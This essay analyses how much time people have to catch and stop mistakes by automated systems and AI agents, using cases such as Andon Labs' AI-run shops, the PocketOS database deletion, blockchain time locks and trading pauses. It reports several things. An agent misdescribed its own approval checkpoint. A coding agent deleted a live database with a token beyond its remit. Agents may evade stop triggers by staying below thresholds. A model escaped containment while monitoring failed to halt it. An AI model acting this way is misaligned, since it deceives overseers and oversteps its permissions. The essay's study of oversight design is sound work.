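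Some large orders are justified, however. In Sterman's simulation of a factory that counts all its unfinished goods, a 20% rise in demand makes the factory temporarily start 42% more production, because it also has to refill its stock. A reviewer who rejected every order that grew faster than sales would prolong the shortage.

### Time to act, but little evidence

A long delivery time gives people longer to correct an order, but it also delays the clearest sign that the order is wrong. Suppose the agent that places 200 orders a day starts choosing the wrong size in 10% of them. The first wrong parcel arrives 14 days later. By then the agent has placed 280 wrong orders, and a person who spots the mistake as soon as the parcel arrives can cancel only the latest 20 for free. At Cloudflare, by contrast, an alert came about three minutes after the faulty change.

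A person who wants to act sooner has to judge the order from information that exists on the day the agent places it. One useful check is how long the goods would last:

**days of supply = (stock on hand + goods on order) ÷ daily use**

For a café that uses 60 napkins a day, an order of 6,000 is a 100-day supply. Someone reviewing the order can notice this before the supplier starts filling it. That review does not help if the order is reasonable today but demand falls before it arrives.

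Better evidence sometimes arrives after the deadline for using it. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses a simulated version of the beer game in which a typhoon might close an import port on day 17. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer has to place any extra orders by day 12. The first warning, on day 11, gives a 50% chance of closure. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. By then it is too late to build up stock, but the importer can still stop ordering more.

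The AI agents overreacted to the first warning. They ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a rule that ordered just enough to cover the expected shortage, and most of them stocked up even as retailers and wholesalers, which the port did not supply directly. The warnings raised average costs with all four AI models, although the increase was statistically significant for only two. Even when the port closed, the warnings did not measurably reduce costs. Joo and colleagues tested each model on ten patterns of customer demand, so they could have missed a small benefit.

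AI agents can still outperform people at the ordinary game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best set-up cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But agents could order very different amounts in repeated games with identical customer demand, and the differences grew towards the factory end of the chain. Giving each agent a fixed budget helped by preventing huge orders after stock ran out.

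A budget does little to prevent smaller swings in orders. In the simulated supply chain of *MANGO Arena* (2026), one AI retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units in successive rounds, although bulk orders saved no money. The simulation blocked only 9 of 864 decisions by AI agents, eight of them because the company could not pay.

### Shops run by AI agents

The research company Andon Labs has let AI agents run several real shops. In the first, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent had instructions not to order much more than 30 of each product, which was about what the storeroom could hold. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. This caused the shop's steepest loss, which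 the limit on quantity could not prevent because the mistake was in the price.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave newer models better research tools but no way to pay, so they had to check with a person before buying anything. The project also added an AI "CEO" built on the same model as the shopkeeper. The CEO approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

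Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a customer who copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody ordered the laptops, because a person still had to make the final purchase. Another agent offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40. It cancelled orders after someone questioned whether the shop could afford the offer and after it had asked Andon Labs for guidance.

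An agent's description of its own checkpoints can also be false. One agent told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill an Amazon basket and stop at the last page, where a person had to click. It had no such script. A company therefore has to confirm in the payment system itself that an order cannot go out without approval.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave its agents more authority. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* reports that an agent called Luna received a corporate card and a $100,000 budget to open a shop in San Francisco. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, states that no person approved the agent's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, listed them as merchandise, and kept ordering candles. By then it had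 spent about $15,000 on stock, far too little for the overall budget to limit its orders.

AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports similar trouble at a café in Stockholm, where the AI agent, Mona, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the likely cause is the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When old orders drop out of the window, the agent orders as if it had never placed them, like a beer game player with a β of zero.

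The agent also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It sent ten orders to another supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a delivery that the agent booked for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, although the driver had no door code or key.

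| Mistake | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|
| MacBooks for $5 | Person responsible for the final purchase | Before the order |
| Onion contract | An employee | Before the agents signed |
| 120 eggs for a café without a stove | Café staff | After the order |
| 3,000 gloves | Café staff | On delivery |

In these cases, people caught the mistake before the order was placed when they controlled the purchase, and after it was placed when the agent did. The cases do not show how often either arrangement fails, because the agents and shops also differed in other ways, and companies and journalists tend to report the most memorable mistakes.

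Cancelling such orders also takes up suppliers' time. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that the café agent often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison argues that a person should check outgoing actions that affect people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

### Checkpoints for an ordering agent

The earliest checkpoint is a spending limit. A company needs limits on each order, on total unpaid commitments, and on the days of supply for each product. The limit on days of supply would have stopped the candle orders long before the shop's budget ran out.

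People can next intervene in the hour before the supplier's cut-off. Checking all 200 orders at three minutes each would take ten hours, but a person can check the 20 largest or most unusual ones in an hour. The software should hold these orders as drafts until then. *Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket purchasing agent that gives its draft orders to a second agent to send to the supplier and, at the same time, to a person for approval. If the second agent does not wait for the person's decision, the person can only recall an order that the supplier may already have accepted.

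Staff also need to be able to cancel directly with the supplier. The café agent ran on a 30-minute cycle, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). If a barista asked such an agent at 15:45 to cancel an order, it might not read the message until after a 16:00 cut-off.

A check before dispatch makes sense when return freight is expensive. In the lamp example, it gives the buyer two days to look at new sales figures and costs at most €300. The buyer can also ask the supplier to send 50 lamps first and wait for confirmation before sending the rest. The buyer then has evidence from the first delivery while most of the order is still in the supplier's warehouse.

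The total number of outstanding orders can reveal a problem that no single order shows. Suppose the company sets an alarm at 3,500 orders, 25% above the usual 2,800. If the agent starts placing 400 orders a day instead of 200, the total grows by 200 a day and triggers the alarm after three and a half days. The first extra delivery would arrive more than ten days after the alarm.

The number of outstanding orders can also rise when the agent has done nothing wrong. If delivery times increase from 14 days to 18, Little's law gives 3,600 outstanding orders at the usual ordering rate. Lost shipments also raise the total because they are never marked as received. In an example from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a formula gave an order quantity of zero because it counted 936 units of a clothing item as on the way. An AI model reviewing that result identified several shipments that had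 never arrived, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210 units. Whoever responds to the alarm should check for overdue deliveries before telling the agent to stop ordering.

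## Adding delay on purpose

The lamp supplier sets its 16:00 cut-off to suit its warehouse, but the cut-off also gives buyers time to cancel for free. Most software actions take effect as soon as they are released, so a designer who wants people to be able to intervene has to add a delay, as the hosting company Railway did after an AI agent deleted a customer's database in April 2026.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

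PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatch in its login details during a routine task in a test copy of the system. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions anywhere in the account.

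The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and its backups seemed to be too.

Railway already had a safeguard against such mistakes. After many pleas from customers who had deleted projects by accident, Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait during which they could undo the deletion, and later extended it to volumes. But the wait applied only on the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, while the API deleted volumes immediately. Automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands at once, according to Railway's account of the incident (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

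Railway's staff already knew about the gap. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API, according to a post on Railway's support forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard.

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later still did not know whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

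PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps disaster backups at a separate site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirm Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Crane and the chief executive were in contact. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the whole recovery took two days, so nearly all of that time passed before the right person started work. With an undo button, Crane could have ended the outage on Friday afternoon.

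### What the 48 hours change

In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains that when a customer deletes a volume, the software schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. It destroys the data at the scheduled time unless someone cancels first.

A Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* confirms that the volume stops working normally as soon as the wait begins. The first effect is therefore still immediate, and L stays close to zero. E grows from seconds to 48 hours, and an undo counts as a halt.

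This immediate freeze is useful because an application that loses its database breaks, and people notice. If the volume kept working until the deadline, L would grow instead of E, but people might not notice anything wrong until the data was permanently gone. Freezing the volume immediately and destroying it later keeps D short and E long.

Two days can still be too short, because a window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. A company that reads its alerts only on weekdays needs at least 72 hours. AWS's *Recycle Bin* lets customers choose the period.

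Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API (*Changelog #0288*). Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays all deletions. Yet on 18 June a customer deleted a live project from the command line, and Railway's support staff replied that deletions by command line or API still took effect immediately and permanently (*Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham, 2026). The customer had deleted a whole project rather than a single volume, so the command may have followed a different path through Railway's code.

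The code that Abdelwahab published before the incident shows how such gaps arise. It deletes a volume immediately if the request does not specify a delay, or if the identity of the user or the change is missing. A safer design would delay the deletion whenever any of this information is missing.

### Four ways to add time

Scheduled deletion is one of several delays a designer can add.

| Added delay | What grows | What a person can do in the added time |
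|---|---|---|
| Scheduled deletion | E if access ends at once, L if it continues until the deadline | Restore the item |
| Hold before release | H | Read the plan and reject it |
| Minimum review period | H, which cannot fall below the minimum | Keep checking, or object after a colleague has approved |
| Limit on actions per hour | H for each action that has to wait, E for the batch as a whole | Stop the remaining actions |

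Railway offers a hold before release called *staged changes*. The dashboard collects a customer's changes and shows what each would alter, but none takes effect until the customer presses a button to deploy them. That hold has no time limit, whereas a minimum review period requires a wait before approval. If a transfer needs ten minutes between request and approval, a reviewer cannot approve it in two seconds, though they can spend the ten minutes on something else.

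A limit on actions per hour helps when harm builds up over many steps. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. With a limit of 500 deletions an hour, this would have taken four days, and an owner who noticed after an hour would have lost 500 files.

The same limit would not have protected PocketOS, where a single request erased everything. A limit protects better if it counts what an action affects, such as gigabytes, customer records or euros, because a single request to delete a whole database would then exceed it.

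### Time locks on blockchain contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a *smart contract* is a program on it that can hold and pay out money. Many projects let the holders of their digital tokens vote on changes to these contracts. A group that governs itself this way is a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO. When a vote passes, the software can make the change without further human action, and payments are hard to reverse.

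A *time lock* keeps an approved change in a public queue for a fixed period before it runs. The change is final but not yet released, so H grows. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) found time locks in three of the ten DAOs it examined. Compound, a lending service, waits 48 hours, and MolochDAO waits seven days.

Without a time lock, an attacker can finish before anyone sees the proposal. In June 2026, an attacker bought just over half the tokens of a project called Token of Power, then proposed, approved and carried out the creation of 10 billion new tokens in a single transaction. The attacker made about $1.59 million, according to Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*. Blockaid counted at least seven such takeovers between June and early August, with losses of about $22 million, and listed missing time locks among the recurring causes.

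The trading platform Drift removed its time locks. A few days later, on 1 April 2026, attackers took control using transactions they had got approved in advance, and made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. The security company Halborn estimates the loss at $285 million. Drift put it at $280 million in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

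These cases suggest that time locks would have helped, but they don't prove it. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, note that a delay protects only if someone can detect the problem and has the authority to cancel the change. In the largest of the seven takeovers, for example, an attacker filed a proposal on 30 June to move BonkDAO's treasury to a private wallet, and spent about $4 million on enough tokens to pass it. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that the vote stayed open for five days. Some holders voted against the proposal, but the attacker had more than a thousand times as many votes. On 6 July the attacker took about $20.5 million from the treasury and also withdrew the original stake.

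Hypernative argues that a time lock would probably have stopped the theft. But the people who voted no had already seen the proposal, and two more days would have helped them only if someone had the power to cancel it.

There is better evidence that advance notice prevents losses when people are watching. Hypernative, which sells monitoring software, describes a similar proposal that targeted the token hyUSD and put about $80,000 and other staked tokens at risk. An alert went out as soon as the proposal appeared, and holders gathered enough votes to make the attacker give up within 24 hours. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K 'hostile governance attack' on DAO* reports that a public warning led to the narrow defeat of a proposal to empty a nearly abandoned fund. In both cases people acted during the voting period, so neither shows what a time lock adds after the vote.

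Voters at Compound approved a grant of 499,000 tokens to a group that would have become the largest voting delegate, but the group's proposal was cancelled after the two sides reached a compromise. The security company Sigma Prime attributes the cancellation to the compromise but does not say whether the 48-hour lock made the compromise possible.

How long a lock should last depends on who can cancel the delayed action. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) analysed 52 emergency interventions with verified timings. Small groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the problem, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks. A 48-hour lock leaves a council plenty of time but may expire before a vote ends. ENS, which assigns readable names to blockchain addresses, has a two-day lock, but it could cancel an approved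 change only through its voting process, which an attacker would already have captured. As a stopgap, ENS gave 3.8 million votes to a contract that can only vote against proposals.

### Holds on suspicious payments

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them wait until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or the police. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

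The customer has already sent the order, but the money has not moved, so the hold extends L and a cancellation is a recall. During those days the bank can ask who the recipient is, and a relative may hear about the payment and object. If the customer still believes the fraudster, they will confirm the payment and the hold will achieve nothing. A similar problem arises when an AI agent pays invoices and the bank sends its question to the agent. The agent will judge the invoice from the same false information, so the bank needs a telephone number for a person.

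British banks publish totals for the fraud they prevent, but these totals cover many kinds of checks and do not show how much multi-day holds saved.

### Five seconds before a strike

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes a much shorter delay for weapons. Its *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement, and that delay would be the minimum for H.

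ARI takes the lower bound from studies of drivers who resume control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot build even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding improves until about seven. The upper bound comes from combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify targets. An operator who watches a live picture for ten seconds is not working from old data, so the research gives little reason to keep a review under ten seconds.

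Drivers in the studies also have an easier task than a weapons operator, who sees a symbol and a confidence score instead of the hazard itself. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 20 words in five seconds. Five seconds may be enough for an attentive operator to notice that the marked target is a friendly aircraft and press a button, but it is too short to ask where the data came from, request a new image or call another unit.

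Suppose the median time is three seconds to spot an obvious error and a minute to check a source, with a σ of 0.8 for both. On the time-reliability curve, about 74% of operators would spot the error within five seconds, but only one in a thousand would finish the check.

ARI cites an incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum would not have solved that problem and argues only that it could make a solution possible.

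A five-second pause before each strike would barely have slowed the air campaign in Iran. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, so the pauses would take up 6% of the time even if one operator handled every target in turn. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since several people can work at once and may have started days earlier.

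By the same arithmetic, a longer review would be feasible. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, which seven reviewers on duty at all times could finish in a day. Ten minutes is also long enough to look at a recent image. Newsweek describes press reports that attribute a strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children, partly to outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

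The main objection is that an enemy without such a delay would shoot first. ARI replies that existing systems tolerate slow data links and that even fast air-defence systems give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and grenades, where there is physically no time to wait, and let commanders waive the minimum delay when operations require it. A wartime rule can hardly do without such a waiver, but commanders are most likely to use it when fighting is fast and operators most need the time.

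### What waiting costs

Delay does the most damage when it holds up a stop, as Uber's one-second suppression of emergency braking did. If programmers find a flaw in a contract, a two-day time lock also holds up the repair, and the public queue may show attackers where the flaw is. Designers can avoid this by delaying only the actions that add risk. Elem and Talmon describe a lending service, Liqwid, whose core team can halt trading with one signature within 5 to 15 minutes. The repair can then go through the normal delay while the service is paused.

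Even a sensible delay inconveniences some users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. The customer could not skip the 48-hour wait, and in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) Railway told another customer that even its staff could not shorten it. Railway could avoid much of this problem by not counting volumes that are waiting for deletion. A customer who has stored someone's medical records by mistake has a better reason to object, since the records remain for two more days.

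People who find a delay annoying look for a way round it, and software often provides one. Roboflow, an image-analysis company, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, but users can empty the trash at once, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. An agent with permission to empty the trash can therefore delete projects permanently without waiting. Only people should have that permission, and the delay should be enforced in the layer that destroys the data, so that every route passes through it. Removing a delay should also take as long as the delay itself. Under that rule, Drift's council could not have dropped its time locks without first waiting for one to expire.

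Poor messages can accidentally defeat the purpose of a delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon repeatedly deleted the same Railway volume because the software reported success but still listed the volume. The message did not mention the 48-hour delay, and the dashboard did not show the volume. An agent that sees the same output might conclude the command had failed and try something more drastic.

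Sometimes the window for intervening closes without anyone checking. In *Deleted data* (willykleitinho), a Railway customer who had taken a few months off from programming forgot when two volumes would be deleted and asked about them a day too late. A second reminder shortly before the deadline takes almost no effort and might have saved the data.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Elem and Talmon compare emergency powers by adding up their expected costs, including the damage that accumulates until someone contains the problem and the disruption that the intervention causes. A similar calculation works for delays. Adding one is worthwhile if

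**p × c × A > W**

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the chance that someone catches and stops it in the added time, and A is the harm avoided by stopping it. W is the loss from waiting, including the good actions that people cancel by mistake. If the delay is too short for people to notice the action, decide and stop it, c is close to zero.

Suppose a company's agents delete old databases, and one deletion in 500 is a mistake that costs €50,000. The expected harm is €100 per deletion. Keeping a deleted database recoverable costs €0.20 an hour, and the company estimates from past mistakes how soon its staff would notice a wrong deletion.

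| Delay | Chance of catching a mistake | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | €30 | €0.20 | €29.80 |
| 24 hours | 70% | €70 | €4.80 | €65.20 |
| 48 hours | 80% | €80 | €9.60 | €70.40 |
| 7 days | 92% | €92 | €33.60 | €58.40 |
| 30 days | 97% | €97 | €144.00 | −€47.00 |

A 48-hour delay is the best of these options. If nobody reads the alerts and the chance of catching a mistake within 48 hours drops to 5%, the delay avoids only €5 of harm but costs nearly €10. In that case, the company should fix the alerts before it considers a longer delay.

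The rule also explains why banks hold only suspicious payments. Suppose each payment is €1,000, and a hold costs €2 in inconvenience and stops half of all frauds. If one in 10,000 ordinary payments is fraudulent, holding an ordinary payment avoids an expected loss of 5 cents. If one in 20 flagged payments is fraudulent, holding a flagged payment avoids an expected loss of €25.

For an urgent security fix, a long review costs more than it saves. If there is a 1% chance that the fix causes €50,000 of damage, even a perfect review avoids only €500 of expected harm. If leaving the hole open costs €1,000 an hour, the review has to finish within half an hour to be worthwhile.

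A is the hardest number to estimate because a few disasters can cost more than all the ordinary mistakes combined. Among the 601 blockchain thefts and failures in which Elem and Talmon judged intervention possible, fewer than 50 caused about 80% of the losses. A company that bases A on its typical mistake will therefore choose delays that are too short. If the database in the example held the only copy of its customers' records and a wrongful deletion cost €5 million, the best delay in the table would be 30 days.

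## Automatic stops with a human decision afterwards

Adding a delay works for a database deletion, which is rarely urgent, but not for work that has to keep running, such as a stock market or an agent that serves customers all day. If that work can go wrong faster than a person can respond, a machine has to stop it under conditions that people set beforehand. A person then decides whether it may resume.

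This removes R from the halt condition, which becomes

**D + S ≤ E**

A robot's sensor stop and the automatic rollback of a staged software release both act automatically and leave the next decision to a person. The person's response time still matters because the process stands idle until they decide, but a slow decision no longer allows further harm.

### From trigger to restart

Suppose an AI agent at an online shop normally pays two refunds a minute, at €30 each. After a faulty update, it starts paying 40 wrong refunds a minute, which costs €1,200 a minute.

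A separate program counts the refunds and is set to stop the agent if there are 20 within a minute (the trigger). The count reaches 20 after 30 seconds, when the shop has lost €600, and the program immediately withdraws the agent's access to the payment system (the stop). New refund requests wait in a queue and no money is paid out (the safe state). An employee takes 12 minutes to trace the fault to the update (the diagnosis), then reinstalls the old version and tests it on ten requests before reopening the queue (the restart).

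Those 12 minutes would have cost another €14,400 without the automatic stop. Instead, they cost perhaps €60, or €5 a minute, in calls from waiting customers. On these figures, the trigger pays for itself even if only one stop in 240 is due to a real fault.

However, people are unlikely to stay attentive through 239 false alarms. Someone who restarts the agent without checking why it stopped loses the shop another €600, provided the trigger is active again before the first refund goes out. The loss can be much larger if staff raise the threshold to get rid of the alarms.

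### Five-minute pauses in stock trading

US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The current rules, called limit up-limit down (LULD), began as a pilot and became permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how they work.

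Computers average a stock's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price, then set a price band around it. The band extends 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands for large companies are twice as wide.

If sellers' lowest asking price falls to $23.75, the stock enters a *limit state*. For the next 15 seconds, buyers can accept the offers at that price and sellers can withdraw them. If any offers remain, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading for five minutes. The same process applies in reverse when buyers' bids reach the upper limit. According to the LULD Plan's website, the pause may last another five minutes if necessary.

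Fifteen seconds is too short for most people to investigate anything, but the wait filters out brief disturbances. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about one in nine limit states led to a pause. If every limit state had stopped trading immediately, an average day would have had 389 pauses instead of 43.

During a pause, investors can find out whether the company has announced bad news or someone has mistyped an order. Nobody has to approve the restart. Each trader decides what price to accept, and the stock can reopen far from its old price if the news justifies it. With price bands alone, the stock of a company that had lost half its value would keep trading near its old price.

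Restarting also carries a risk, because trading can resume moments before the new price bands arrive. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has proposed requiring its members to ensure that the bands are in place first, according to the National Law Review.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved different defaults for overnight trading. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) says this trading will start on major exchanges on 6 December 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), most stocks will have price bands of at least 20% either way between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Hitting a band blocks trades beyond it but does not trigger a pause. The listing exchange may halt a stock if it judges that necessary, and the stock then stays halted for the rest of the night. The SEC expects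 more buyers and sellers in the next session.

| | Daytime | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops trading | Automatic rule | Exchange, at its discretion |
| When trading resumes | After five minutes, unless extended | In a later session |

### How well the pauses work

The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that the daytime bands needed no adjustment. But its report mainly counts events and compares them with the previous year, when there were fewer limit states and pauses. These counts cannot show how prices would have moved without the rules.

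Evidence from individual episodes is mixed. During the 2010 flash crash, trading in a major stock-index future paused automatically for just five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to a joint report US regulators published that September. This is encouraging, but a single case does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down rules triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other securities. Because trading had stopped in some funds and stocks but not others, traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth. Each pause followed the rules, but together the pauses removed information that traders needed to bring prices back into line.

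In January 2016, China had a rule that paused its whole stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the first pause ending, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors who expect a closure have a reason to sell before it comes, so an automatic stop can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt.

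AI agents might also adapt to a stop they know about. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, may learn to evade oversight. An agent in the refund example could evade the stop by paying 19 wrong refunds a minute. A second limit, on the daily total, would catch that.

### Seconds instead of minutes

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that detects and repairs harmful actions by AI agents, and measures how long this takes. Developers write each rule in plain language, with a trigger, a check and a remedy. For example, after an agent runs code, the system might check whether the agent copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy and looks for other exposed files. The system then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

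The tests of AIR used agents that write code, do household tasks in a simulation, or use a web browser. The check time runs from when a rule is triggered until AIR decides that something has gone wrong. The response time covers containment and repair.

| Agent | Check | Response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 17.4 s |
| Household simulation | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 30.8 s |
| Browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 37.7 s |

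A supervisor who needs ten minutes would take at least 16 times as long. But AIR checks a step only after the agent has completed it, which is too late if the step's first effect can't be undone. The researchers considered 445 of the code agent's 567 incidents impossible to repair, for example because the agent had posted a private file online. AIR repaired the other 122. For the irreversible incidents, its main benefit was the new rule, which took another 49 seconds on average to write.

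AIR detected about 96% of incidents with the code agent, 100% in the household simulation and 94% in the browser. The researchers wrote the rules from the test's descriptions of the risks, so an unfamiliar kind of harm would be harder to catch. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection rates ranged from 85% to 96%.

The checks raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 tasks a day would have about seven unnecessary stops daily. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer in the two settings where Xiao and colleagues measured this.

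AIR asks the agent to judge its own action, so an agent that misunderstood the situation when it acted may misunderstand it again when it checks. AIR suggests referring cases to a person when the agent has low confidence, but an agent can be confident and wrong. Someone also has to decide whether to rerun the interrupted task and whether the new rule is so broad that it will block legitimate work.

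### When an alert does not stop anything

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an OpenAI incident in September 2026 in which monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Detection and acknowledgement took at most 18 minutes of the nearly three-hour delay, so faster detection could have saved only a few minutes.

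A stop command can also appear to succeed while the process continues. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions while they work. The service can block some conversations automatically, but for others it only sends an alert. If an alert lists a request as paused, that means only that the service has registered a block. Developers still have to check whether their own software has stopped and what the agent had already done.

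The refund shop should therefore confirm a stop by checking that payments have ceased, not by relying on the stop command's status. If money is still moving ten seconds later, a second mechanism can block the account at the bank. If each mechanism fails once in 20 attempts, both would fail together once in 400, but only if they don't share a network connection or password. Staff can find shared weaknesses like these by disabling the first mechanism during a drill.

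### What happens if nobody answers

A stop at two in the morning may go unanswered until the office opens, so someone has to choose in advance what the system does in the meantime.

| Default | What the refund agent does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Resumes after 15 minutes | The fault resumes too |
| Hold | Stays stopped until someone answers | Customers wait all night |
| Reduce scope | Pays only small refunds, up to €500 in total | Some of these may still be wrong |
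| Roll back | Hands over to the previous version | The old version may have the same fault |
| Let permission expire | Loses payment access at a set time unless someone renews it | A forgotten renewal stops healthy work |

Holding the agent for 12 hours costs the shop €3,600 at €5 a minute. If the agent instead resumes 15 minutes after each stop and the fault is still present, it issues €600 of wrong refunds before the trigger stops it again. That happens about 46 times in a night and costs nearly €28,000 in wrong refunds. After a false alarm, resuming after 15 minutes costs only €75. Holding is therefore cheaper on average if more than about 11% of night-time alarms are real.

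The shop could do better by combining the two, letting the agent resume after the first stop and hold after the second. A false alarm would still cost €75, while a real fault would cost only €600 more in refunds than holding from the start. This works because each wrong refund is small. An agent that might delete the customer database should not resume when nobody is awake to check it.

Unlike the other defaults, expiring permission works even if every stop command fails. If an agent's access lasts 30 minutes, it ends within 30 minutes of the last renewal. This protection fails if the agent can renew its own access or if a script renews it without checking anything.

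### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop a paper shredder, but a car in traffic needs a controlled stop, preferably out of the way of other vehicles. Moving to a safer place can cause harm if the machine's software misclassifies what has happened. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but this car should have stayed where it was until a person had checked the situation.

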